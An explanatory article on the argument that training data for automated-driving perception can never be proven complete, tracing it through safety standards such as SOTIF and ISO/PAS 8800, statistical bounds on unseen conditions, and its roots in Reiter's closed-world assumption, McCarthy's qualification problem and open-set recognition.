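# The open-world argument that training data can never be proven complete

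## What would it mean for training data to be complete?

Training data are the examples from which engineers fit a machine-learning model. For instance, a model that finds pedestrians for an automated car learns from many road images in which the pedestrians are labelled. Such data are complete if they cover every condition relevant to safe behaviour in the intended use. According to the open-world argument, nobody can prove that data are complete for an open world, meaning an environment, such as a public road, whose possible conditions nobody can list in advance. The argument's strength depends on what "complete" means, and engineers use the word in several senses.

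### Examples in place of a specification

In conventional software development, programmers produce code from written requirements, such as a rule that a car must brake when an object is within its stopping distance. When the program fails a test, someone can trace the failure to a faulty line and fix it.

A neural network starts as a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. A training algorithm repeatedly feeds labelled examples through the function, measures how far each output is from its label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody can point to a parameter that contains one. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a toy system that sorts photographs into dogs and cats. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, its developers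 have no line of code to fix. They fitted the network to the training pictures and have to expect some errors on others.

The examples are then the fullest description anyone has of what the network should do. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of methods for showing that learned components are safe enough to use, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) write that the data "encode the requirements". This is partly deliberate, since engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write the specification. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, calls the result a "specification paradox" in its slides *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023): if a team learns a function from data because the behaviour is "unspecifiable", how does it define the conditions under which the function is safe? Testing on more data from the same source is of limited help, because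 a condition that the collectors missed in the training set is likely to be missing from the test set too.

In conventional projects, safety engineers check that a requirements document is complete before anyone builds the system, because a hazard that no requirement mentions will probably go untested too. When training examples take over the document's role, it is natural to ask whether they are complete. Ashmore and colleagues list completeness as one of four properties a dataset should have, along with relevance, balance and accuracy. A collection of German road signs, however large, is irrelevant to a car for British roads. Animal photographs are incomplete as a dataset if they show a species against only one kind of background, because the model may then learn the background.

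### All inputs, all condition types, or enough data

In the most literal sense, training data are complete if they contain every input the model could receive. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible values for each pixel. There are 256 to the power of 65,536 such images, a number with about 158,000 digits. No one could collect them, and almost all are meaningless noise. The argument that training data can never be complete in this sense is correct but uninteresting, because it applies equally to a program that reads handwritten postcodes.

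The survey therefore separates all the inputs a model can accept from the operational domain, the far smaller set it may receive in its intended environment, such as images taken with a fly on the camera lens. It treats inputs caused by faults elsewhere in the system, such as a cracked lens, and inputs crafted by an attacker as further sets with their own completeness problems.

Within the operational domain, engineers usually count kinds of situation rather than individual images. A condition type, such as "pedestrian at night in rain", is a class of situations that they treat as the same, and data are complete in this sense if they include adequate examples of every type. Anyone can check this given a list of types, which is finite even if it is long (ten attributes with five values each already give almost ten million combinations). The list is hard to draw up because no rule determines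 how finely to divide the types. "Pedestrian at night in rain" covers a man under an umbrella, a woman pushing a wheelchair and a child in a dark poncho, and splitting it into narrower types exposes gaps in the data that the broader label had hidden.

For automated vehicles, such a list starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which the makers designed the system. A company might restrict its cars to certain streets of one city, below a certain speed and outside snowstorms. The automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, has to cope with whatever occurs inside those limits. An edge case here means a condition that is absent from the training data or rare in it. Snow is an edge case for a model trained only in a desert city, even if it would not surprise a human driver.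 Usage varies, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reserves the term for examples near the boundary of the class that the model is learning, such as an object that only just counts as a pedestrian.

Others who ask whether a dataset is complete want to know whether it is enough for a required level of performance. This is a statistical question, and covering every type of condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dataset to be enough. In Wiesbrock's dog-and-cat example, the system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and the supplier has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another picks 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86%. Both test sets are complete in the sense that they cover both types of animal, but neither gives the accuracy for Germany, which is 90.7% because there are roughly three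 dogs to every four cats. The data must also be representative, with each type occurring in the same proportion as in the real population.

Conversely, a system can meet its accuracy target even if its training data lacks a type of condition. If a condition makes up one input in 10,000, getting it wrong every time lowers average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. When that condition is a person lying in the road, average accuracy is a poor guide to safety. A target that weighted errors by the harm they do would give this one more weight, and one of the main replies to the open-world argument builds on that idea. The argument itself concerns whether the data covers every type of condition.

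### Safety cases and unknown hazards

Manufacturers who try to prove a dataset complete usually do so because they need it as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the definition currently used for autonomous vehicles goes back to Def Stan 00-56, a British defence standard. A safety case for a learned component has to address conditions missing from the component's training data. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* describes one way to do this, a "coverage argument", in which developers argue that safety-relevant cases are very likely, though not certain, to be either in the data already or so similar to examples in the data that the right label follows automatically.

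The car industry's vocabulary for the exceptions comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called SOTIF. The standard deals with hazards that arise without any component failing. For example, a car may not recognise an overturned lorry even though its camera works perfectly and its software runs as written. ISO calls such limits functional insufficiencies and notes that they are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

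SOTIF sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour in the system concerned. This gives four areas.

| | Known scenarios | Unknown scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: the system behaves safely and the engineers know it | Area 4: the system would behave safely, though nobody has considered the scenario |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: engineers evaluate the risk and change the function until it is acceptable | Area 3: engineers must show that the remaining risk is acceptable without having a list of the scenarios |

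Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, go through the standard clause by clause and make two points that the usual diagram of the areas can obscure. First, the size of an area shows how many scenarios it contains, not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how much harm they do. Second, engineers evaluate known scenarios explicitly but have to rely on statistical testing for unknown ones.

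Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) point out in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that there is no objective definition of the border between known and unknown scenarios, since each manufacturer or testing body has its own scenario database. A condition can therefore be unknown to one company while a competitor has thousands of recordings of it.

### What the standards ask for

Four documents matter most here, and only one covers the completeness of data in any detail. The oldest, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It assumes that the intended function is safe as long as everything works, so a network that runs exactly as trained and misses a pedestrian falls largely outside its scope. The 2018 edition is still current, and a revision had reached the working-draft stage by March 2026.

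ISO 21448 covers the hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out. As Reichenbächer and colleagues report, it calls for "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space" and for evidence that the residual risk (the risk that remains after all safety measures) from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". The standard also requires manufacturers to set up monitoring of vehicles in use, because new hazards may emerge after release. It thus accepts that some scenarios will stay unknown. It has no metric for how complete a set of scenarios is, according to Birkemeyer and colleagues, who think a proper safety argument needs one. The 2022 edition remains in force while ISO works on a successor, which entered the working-draft stage in July 2026.

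ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with data directly. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and it extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to systems that use AI. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a guide by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, lists the properties the specification names for datasets, including completeness, representativeness and independence (no leakage between training and test sets). Complete data cover the defined input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the car is to drive at night. Completeness is therefore relative to an input space that somebody has defined beforehand. In the specification's introduction, ISO states that applications are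 too varied and the technology changes too fast for it to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, and it asks for an assurance argument specific to each project. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

UL 4600, an American standard titled UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is built around the safety case. Its third edition, the latest, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined the version put to the vote, found that it sets out claims about sensing, perception and machine learning but gives manufacturers some freedom in how to support them. To support the claim that perception performs acceptably, they must at least report how often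 the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that do not exist. The standard's long lists of prompts push people writing a safety case to consider exceptional conditions in the ODD. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* observes that they must still define what "safe" means for their product and show that they have achieved it.

### An open problem in practice

Ashmore and colleagues ended their 2019 chapter on data with a table of eleven open challenges, including how to measure completeness with respect to the operational domain. Engineers can already plot how often each feature occurs, compare densely sampled regions with sparse ones, and search for large regions of the input space that contain no samples. But these methods only find gaps among the features that somebody has chosen to measure. If those features are weather and time of day, the methods will not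 detect that the dataset contains no one on crutches.

Some practitioners say they lack criteria for judging whether training data are complete. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners, most of them in the automotive and telecommunications industries, for 60 to 90 minutes each. One theme of the study was "unclear completeness criteria", and six of the ten described missing requirements on the variety of the data and missing criteria for completeness. One recalled an instruction to collect data in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Five said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for machine learning, and one complained that ISO 26262 does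 not cover whether the data are right and representative. The interviews predate ISO/PAS 8800, and ten people chosen for their variety cannot show how common the complaint is. However, a new standard will not easily fix another problem the study recorded, which is that the design domain depends on the available data. Engineers are supposed to fix the domain first and then collect data to fill it.

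Birkemeyer and colleagues ran into the same problem in testing. They screened 892 articles on generating driving scenarios and analysed the 159 that were relevant. They found it infeasible to assess whether a method covers everything, because there are too many options, but a single missing element is enough to show that it doesn't. None of the automated methods covered all the elements the researchers thought were probably relevant to real roads, including ordinary ones such as gravel, yellow lane markings, a dead bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes and snow. They did think that complete coverage of a delimited ODD was possible.

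More recent work has made the demands on data more precise without removing this asymmetry. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) argues that performance requirements for a learned component depend on a well-defined and validated ODD from which engineers sample the data, and that the surrounding system must keep out inputs from outside that ODD. Abbaspour and colleagues turn requirements into items that a reviewer can check off. Their example of a proper requirement is that the real-world test set shall contain at least 2,200 frames. A reviewer can verify that number but cannot tell from it whether the frames include the conditions that matter.

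Wiesbrock, writing in September 2026, comes closest to a measurable notion of completeness. He calls the verification of completeness and representativeness "the real challenge of testing AI systems". He describes the ODD as an ontology, a structured catalogue of the things that can occur and how they relate, and attaches a probability to each part. He uses this to derive representative test cases and a rule for when testing may stop, and demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation. The same catalogue can help to assess the balance of training data. A team that adopts it can measure exactly how well its data match the catalogue, but the catalogue matches the railway only if the people who wrote it thought of everything.

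## How does the open-world argument run?

Engineers usually state the open-world argument in a sentence or two. A fuller version comes from four engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. They describe automated driving as an open-world problem whose variability is "practically infinite". Developers can sample only a finite amount of data from it, so some gap between the data and the ODD will always remain. Step by step, the argument runs:

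1. An open environment holds unboundedly many condition types that matter for safe behaviour.
2. A training dataset is finite, so it contains examples of only finitely many condition types.
3. The data give no warrant for how the system will behave under a condition type they do not cover.
4. Therefore the data are incomplete, and there are conditions under which nothing in the data warrants the system's behaviour.
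5. Nobody can show otherwise by inspecting the data.

The incompleteness follows from the first two premises alone. The third explains why a gap in the data matters, and it is open to dispute because networks often handle things they were not trained on. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* defends it by comparing examples with rules. A rule such as "brake when an object is within stopping distance" applies to a potentially infinite number of cases, including objects its writer never thought of. A labelled example gives the right answer for one case, and how far the network generalizes from it depends on the training. The report therefore calls a training set "necessarily incomplete" and no adequate substitute for a specification. However, written rules also have gaps, as early AI researchers found.

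The last step depends on what a reviewer can compare the data with. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes two questions about completeness. The first is whether a team's catalogue of scenarios describes everything relevant in its driving recordings, which a reviewer could answer by going through the recordings. The second is whether the recordings contain everything relevant in the ODD. To answer that, the reviewer would have to know what is on the roads but missing from the recordings.

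### Why the conditions may have no limit

The most familiar reason is that ordinary factors can combine in a very large number of ways. Suppose a team describes each moment on the road by 20 factors, such as the weather, the light, the road surface and the type of the nearest road user, and allows five values for each. That gives 5^20, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A 21st factor would multiply the total by five.

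No fleet comes close to logging that many. Alphabet's chief executive said in October 2026 that its robotaxi business, Waymo, had passed 300 million autonomous miles, as the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 reported in *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is 10 million hours of driving. If the cars had logged one situation every second and never repeated a combination, they would have 36 billion, about 0.04% of the total. Meeting every combination once would take roughly 800 billion miles with no repeats. With repeats, the distance would be about 33 times as long even if all combinations were equally common, which they are not.

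The 95 trillion combinations are a problem only if many factors together can change what the car should do. Some combinations never occur, such as heavy snow in a heatwave, and a great many call for the same behaviour. If factors mattered only in pairs, the team would need examples of just 4,750 pairs of values, which a modest dataset could contain.

The safety engineer Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, thinks ordinary things do combine in this way. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He might have driven between them, but he slowed down because something looked odd, and then realised the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a leash he could not see.

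Context can also change what a familiar object means. In Koopman's main example, a person rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, an automated car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding a portable sign, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good dataset will contain people, poles and stop signs. But if the team's 20 factors do not include whether the pole is fixed, the two scenes count as the same condition and the coverage figures show no gap. Other clues may not help, since the roadworks might be out of sight around a corner.

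A missing factor is harder to deal with than the 95 trillion combinations, which a team can at least count. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019), from another group at Bosch, adds that the relevant factors depend on the vehicle. Metal structures by the road may matter to a car with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant to a car whose sensors it doesn't affect. A list of factors that worked for one design may therefore be wrong for the next.

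Finally, new things enter the world, and fashions and technologies change. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when collecting many of the datasets used to train detectors. A detector trained on such data would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. This reason does not depend on large numbers. A dataset that covered every condition on the day a car went on sale could be incomplete a year later, and an inspector on the first day could not have foreseen what would be missing.

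### Does "unboundedly many" have to mean infinite?

Poddey and colleagues write of "infinitely many" characteristics, while Koopman writes more cautiously that there are, "for practical purposes, an infinite number" of edge cases. The claim of literal infinity is hard to defend for a digital system. The number of possible camera images is vast but finite, so a network that processes one image at a time can distinguish only finitely many conditions.

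Having infinitely many possible situations would not be enough to make completeness unprovable, because engineers can sometimes verify a whole range at once, such as every speed between 0 and 30 miles an hour. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines the volume of a scenario space as the product of the widths of all the continuous ranges and the number of options for each discrete factor. Coverage is the verified volume divided by the total. It can reach 100% of a space with infinitely many points, but only for the factors that somebody has named.

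The argument works better if "unboundedly many" means that nobody has a list of the conditions, or even a number that they are known not to exceed. A result in statistics shows why this matters more than sheer size. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, ask how common the commonest category that a sample has missed could be. If there are M possible categories and n independent observations, a simple upper limit is

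ln(M/α) / n,

where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. Take a million drives, a 5% chance of error and the 95 trillion combinations above. With 95% confidence, no combination missing from the data turns up in more than about one drive in 28,000. For a single category the limit would be about one drive in 330,000. Going from one category to 95 trillion makes the guarantee only about 12 times weaker, because M enters through its logarithm.

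This falls well short of completeness, since trillions of combinations could still be missing, each rarer than the limit. It also assumes that the probabilities stay the same from drive to drive. But it shows that an enormous list is more manageable than an unknown one. Colombi and colleagues prove that when the number of categories has no known maximum, no useful formula of this kind can be fixed before seeing the data and be valid in every case. They can still derive limits from the pattern of what the sample contains, given a mild assumption about how the probabilities add up.

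### Is it only the problem of induction?

No number of observed instances can prove a universal claim about a population that nobody can examine in full. If "never proven complete" meant only that, it would be true but not very interesting, because the same limit applies to the claim that a car's brakes work on every road.

The argument relies partly on this general limit. An inspector checking the claim that all 10,000 bolts in a batch can hold a two-tonne load could test every bolt. If that were too expensive, the inspector could test a random sample and state, with some confidence, the largest number of bolts likely to be faulty. The same approach is difficult to apply when estimating how many condition types a dataset has missed.

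Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, study the general version of this problem, which is to estimate from a sample how many distinct classes a population contains. They show that a sample can support a lower limit on the number of classes, but an upper limit that holds at its stated confidence level will often be infinite, because a population could contain a huge number of extremely rare classes that leave almost no trace in the sample. In one of their applications, 2,586 gene fragments came from 1,825 different genes, and 1,434 of those genes appeared only once. Their method estimated a lower bound of about 7,400 genes in total, but it could not determine how many more there might be. Statisticians can estimate the combined probability of the unseen classes more reliably, but that does not reveal what those classes are or how many exist.

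The test is also less independent than the inspector's, since a bolt breaks whether or not anyone expected it to. Engineers who judge a dataset against a catalogue of conditions tend to use the same assumptions about the road that guided their data collection. If one of those assumptions is false, the tests can still appear to support it, because the people who designed them shared it. Poddey and colleagues call this a "misleading argument" and consider it worse than having no evidence.

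The population also changes while the engineers are sampling it. All induction assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. That assumption is usually reasonable for a batch of bolts, but people who train models on road data know in advance that it will be false to some degree. So "never proven" is a stronger claim about road data than about bolts. It doesn't follow that evidence about the data is worthless, or that a larger and more varied dataset is no better than a small one.

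### What follows about safety

People who use the argument often conflate four conclusions that need different premises: that the data are incomplete, that nobody can prove them complete, that the system is unsafe, and that nobody can show it to be safe.

No rule fixes how finely to divide condition types, so the claim that the data are incomplete needs an unlimited number of types that each mark a difference in how the car should behave. This is plausible for a city but less obvious for a motorway, where *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) holds that engineers know all the typical conditions, objects and behaviour. The same paper still considers it prohibitively slow and expensive to test every combination within a single ODD.

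Nobody can prove that training data is complete, because nobody has a list of types that is known to be exhaustive. Nobody could prove it even if the data happened to cover everything, so the lack of a proof is not evidence that anything in particular is missing.

Developers can prove a weaker kind of completeness if they add assumptions. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats recording traffic scenarios like collecting a set of cards, and calculates how many a team must record to be confident of having every category above a chosen frequency. For example, a team needs about 30,000 randomly sampled scenarios to have a 95% chance of recording one particular category that makes up one scenario in 10,000. The method doesn't cover categories rarer than the chosen frequency, and the result holds for future traffic only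 if that traffic resembles the recordings.

Incomplete data show that a system is unsafe only if it also behaves dangerously under some of the missing conditions, and these are common or harmful enough in total to make the risk unacceptable. A car may do the right thing even when the data give no grounds for predicting what it will do. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar sign for a different one when both require it to stop, so the error causes no hazard. They also point out that a rare case is not necessarily difficult. How much risk very rare conditions can add up to is an empirical question.

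If "safe" meant free of all risk, it would follow that nobody can show the system to be safe. Poddey and colleagues call a risk-free system "perfectly valid" and say that no complex system in an open context will ever be one. They aim instead for a "valid" system, which bears no unreasonable risk. They think even this rests on assumptions that cannot be formally proven, so they want developers to keep monitoring those assumptions after release. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) agrees with SOTIF that developers can never eliminate the uncertainty of an open world but must show that the residual risk is acceptable. Unprovable completeness therefore implies unprovable safety only if complete data are the only adequate evidence that the risk is acceptable, and none of the five steps supports that assumption.

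Some of the argument's best-known advocates don't assume it either. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, which Koopman co-wrote, says there may be technical ways to achieve acceptable safety despite a heavy tail of hazards, but that nobody can ignore the probability of substantial risk remaining after release. In his later essay, Koopman writes that the safety question "was never about catching them all". He asks whether companies can catch enough edge cases that people will be willing to live with the rest. He answers that robotaxis are not there yet and that getting there is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He bases this on the industry's record so far and on how heavy he expects the tail to be, so a reader could accept all five steps of the argument and still think he is too pessimistic.

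## Where does the argument come from in logic and early AI?

Researchers met the problem behind the open-world argument in the 1960s and 1970s, when many of them hoped to write a program's knowledge by hand as sentences of formal logic, from which the program would deduce what to do. They needed to know when a program may treat something missing from its records as false, and how it can act on a rule whose exceptions nobody can list. Both questions also arise when a program learns from examples instead of handwritten sentences.

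### Treating what is missing as false

The computer scientist Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a workshop paper that became a book chapter in 1978, compared two ways of answering questions from a database. Under the open-world assumption, a program gives only the answers it can prove. Under the closed-world assumption, it also treats a simple positive statement as false whenever it fails to prove it. If DB is the database and P(c) is such a statement, for instance "flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse", the rule is:

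if DB ⊬ P(c), add ¬P(c),

where ⊬ means "does not prove" and ¬ means "not". The program then works from the database together with everything the rule has added.

One of Reiter's examples has four teachers, three students and a table with four entries for who teaches whom. Under the open-world assumption, the question "Who does not teach student B?" returns no names, because the table contains no negative statements. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns the two teachers who have no entry for B. Without this assumption, someone would have to enter the eight pairs that do not hold. In larger databases, the negative facts vastly outnumber the positive ones. If an airline serves 100 cities and flies 400 direct routes, counting each direction separately, its database would need 9,500 more entries for the routes it doesn't fly.

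The closed-world assumption is sound for a flight timetable. The airline lists every flight it operates, so a traveller who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to New York can conclude that there is none. That conclusion depends on how the airline compiled the timetable, which can't be established from the timetable itself. In *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), Reiter considers a database with partial records. Suppose nobody knows whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago, so the database has no entry for the route. Under the closed-world assumption, it follows that no such flight exists.

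The closed-world rule, which treats whatever a program can't prove as false, can sometimes produce a contradiction. If a database states only that a or b has some property, the program can't prove that either one has it, so the rule denies it of both. But Reiter showed that this can't happen in a consistent database made up of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one positive part. Any plain list of flights is such a database, so a timetable with half its flights missing produces no contradiction that would reveal the gaps. A user needs information from outside the list to know that it is complete, and so does a reviewer of driving data.

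### Exceptions that nobody can list

Rules about actions raise a further difficulty because nobody can list every precondition an action needs to succeed. McCarthy (1977) called this the qualification problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*. He used an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. To solve it, a program needs some common knowledge about boats, such as that people who get into one and propel it to another point on the shore will then be there. This is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. If someone adds those conditions, a critic can ask about a diesel boat whose exhaust is hit by dung from a passing hawk.

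McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) adds that the rowlocks must be unbroken and fit the oars. It also describes a stubborn solver who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. The solver then objects to the intended solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat.

In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith credit McCarthy with a better-known example, the potato in the tailpipe. A car will start only if it has fuel, a connected battery, intact wiring and no potato in the tailpipe. They separate three difficulties: the program's language may lack the terms for some conditions, it may be infeasible to write all the conditions down, and it may take too long to check them before every action. They address the second and third but set the first aside. For road data, missing terms are often the most serious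 difficulty, as with the stop sign whose pole may or may not be fixed in the ground.

The qualification problem is about whether an action will succeed. It is easy to confuse with the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had named in 1969. The frame problem is how to express what an action leaves unchanged. Painting a block does not move it, and switching on a light does not change anything's colour, but a program that uses ordinary logic cannot rely on either fact unless someone has stated it. With 50 actions and 200 facts that might change, it could need up to 10,000 such statements. McCarthy suspected that a good solution to the qualification problem might also solve the frame problem, though he had not fully worked out how.

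The open-world argument comes from the qualification problem, which is the difficulty of listing everything that could prevent an action from working. For example, nobody knows of a limit on the number of things that could stop a boat. By contrast, the statements about what an action leaves unchanged are tedious to write but finite in number once someone has fixed the actions and the facts.

### Acting without the full list

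People act without first ruling out everything that could go wrong, and researchers wanted programs to do the same. Reiter described a family of methods called default reasoning, in which a program assumes something unless it can deduce the contrary. In ordinary logic, a rule that birds fly has to exclude penguins, ostriches and every other exception, so a program must prove that a bird called Tweety is none of these before concluding that she flies. With a default, the program concludes that she flies unless it can prove that she is an exception. The closed-world assumption is one such default. Another, used for the frame problem, lets a program assume that an action changes nothing unless it can deduce otherwise.

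McCarthy's method, circumscription, is to conjecture that the only things with a certain property are those that the known facts force to have it. He demonstrates it with a program that wants to move block A, which is sitting on block B, onto block C:

1. The program has a general rule that moving one block onto another succeeds unless something prevents it.
2. It collects what it knows about prevention. A move fails if either object is not a block, if something is on top of either, or if the block to be moved is too heavy.
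3. It circumscribes "prevents", which means conjecturing that nothing prevents the move except what these facts require.
4. It checks the known obstacles. A and C are blocks. The only stacking on record is A on B, so by a second circumscription nothing is on top of A or C. Nothing it knows implies that A is too heavy.
5. It concludes that nothing prevents the move and that A will end up on C.

In symbols, let F(P) be the known facts about a property P, and let Φ be any other property that someone wants to try in its place. Circumscription allows the program to use

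[F(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)).

In words, if Φ satisfies all the facts about P, and everything with Φ also has P, then only things with Φ have P. Suppose the only facts are that A, B and C are blocks. The property "is A, B or C" satisfies them, so circumscription yields the conjecture that there are no other blocks. If we then add the fact that D is a block, that property no longer satisfies the facts and the conjecture no longer follows. Circumscription also handles the case where the closed-world rule fails. From "A or B is a block" it yields that either A is the only block or B is, which is consistent.

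In ordinary logic, adding facts never removes a conclusion, because the old proof remains valid. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and default reasoning and circumscription lack it. In Reiter's example, a travel-planning program assumes that its customer will start from Palo Alto and plans the whole trip. If it is then told that the customer is starting from Los Angeles, it has to undo the first leg and possibly the last. It can do this only if it has kept a record of which parts of the plan depend on the assumption.

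The conclusions also depend on how well the program searched for relevant facts. McCarthy points out that the conjecture in the third step is true only if the program found everything that could prevent the move. He writes that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles, because by convention there are no bridges that the puzzle does not mention, "while in life it is a rule of conjecture". A default therefore lets a program act without showing that its knowledge is complete.

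It doesn't estimate how often the action will fail, either. McCarthy doubted that probabilities would solve the problem, because people settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they think of the unusual possibilities, let alone assign them probabilities. This is a good objection to assigning a probability to each conceivable mishap at one riverbank, but it is weaker for a fleet of cars, because the operator can count how often something unexpected happens.

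Ginsberg and Smith found that exceptions soon acquire exceptions of their own. If block B stands where block A is supposed to go, it prevents the move. If the two blocks are joined, B moves out of the way as A arrives and the move succeeds, unless a third block is holding B in place. Ginsberg and Smith propose deriving such exceptions from general constraints, such as that two objects cannot be in the same place at once. From the constraint that an engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, a program can work out that a potato in the exhaust pipe will stop the car. It can work out the same for a rag, even if nobody has mentioned rags.

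Like other written rules, such a constraint covers cases its writer never thought of, but it does not determine whether a potato in the tailpipe will stop the engine or the engine will blow out the potato. Ginsberg and Smith therefore need someone to specify which constraints can block which actions.

### From logical theories to trained models

A model that must choose among the classes it was trained on behaves as if the world were closed. An image classifier typically has one output for each class, such as car, cyclist and pedestrian. A final step called softmax turns its scores into probabilities that add up to one, so no probability is left for anything else. The detector that mistakes an electric-scooter rider for a pedestrian is choosing the best match from a list that doesn't contain the right answer. Database users can drop the closed-world rule by reading a missing entry as "unknown",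 but the classifier's users can't, because the assumption is built into the form of its output.

An exception missing from a dataset is like a qualification missing from a rule. Suppose a training set contains thousands of recordings in which a car stops at a stop sign and then drives on, but none in which a road worker is holding the sign. A model fitted to these recordings may learn a regularity much like the rule about boats, which holds unless something prevents it, but the data contain no indication of what that something might be.

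Safety engineers now also use "closed-world assumption" in a second sense. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses it to mean the assumption that the training, test and run-time data are independent samples from the same distribution. This assumption can hold when the data are incomplete, since a small sample may miss a rare traffic sign. It can also fail when the list of classes is complete, for instance if a team collects all its images by day and the car drives at night. The question of completeness is closer to Reiter's original sense.

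The comparison with logic is weaker for cases that lie between the recorded ones. From a timetable that lists flights from Vancouver to Toronto and Calgary, a program can't conclude anything about flights to Chicago, because a logical theory has no measure of how near one fact is to another. A statistical model, however, interpolates between examples. If it has learned from pedestrians in light rain and in heavy rain, it will probably recognise one in moderate rain, even with no example of that case. A missing example is therefore often much less serious than a missing fact, and anyone who treats every gap in a dataset like a gap in a proof will overestimate the danger.

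In other ways, a trained model is worse than a logic-based system. A program that uses logic under the open-world assumption returns no answer when its facts do not settle the question, whereas a standard classifier returns one for every input, even one far from its training data. An engineer can also trace a default conclusion back to the assumption behind it and withdraw both. A classifier has no list of the assumptions its outputs depend on, and correcting the classifier usually requires retraining it.

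### Open-set recognition and open-space risk

Computer vision's version of the closed world is the "closed set". In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues observed that almost all recognition experiments had tested algorithms only on classes known during training. They defined a harder problem, open-set recognition, in which objects of unknown classes appear during testing and the algorithm must be able to answer "unknown".

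They illustrate it with a classifier that learns to tell dogs from frogs and birds. It represents each picture as a point in a space of measured features and, in the simplest version, separates the dogs from the rest with a flat boundary. Everything on the dogs' side counts as a dog. A picture of a raccoon may land on that side, far from any picture of a dog, and the classifier will still label it "dog" because no training example limits how far the label extends.

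Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from the known data open space, and say that there is no good basis there for assigning the label. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, make the boundary explicit. They draw a small ball of radius r around each training example of the class, and a large ball S around the whole region under consideration. Open space, O, is the part of S outside all the small balls. If f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the label "dog" and 0 elsewhere, the open-space risk is

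R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Open space risk is the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies in open space, far from any pictures of dogs in the training data. If the region has an area of 100 and only 5 of it is near such pictures, the risk is 0.95. Shrinking the region to an area of 8, including the same 5, lowers the risk to 0.375. A learning algorithm for open-set recognition is designed to keep both this risk and the errors on the training data low, with a constant that sets their relative weight.

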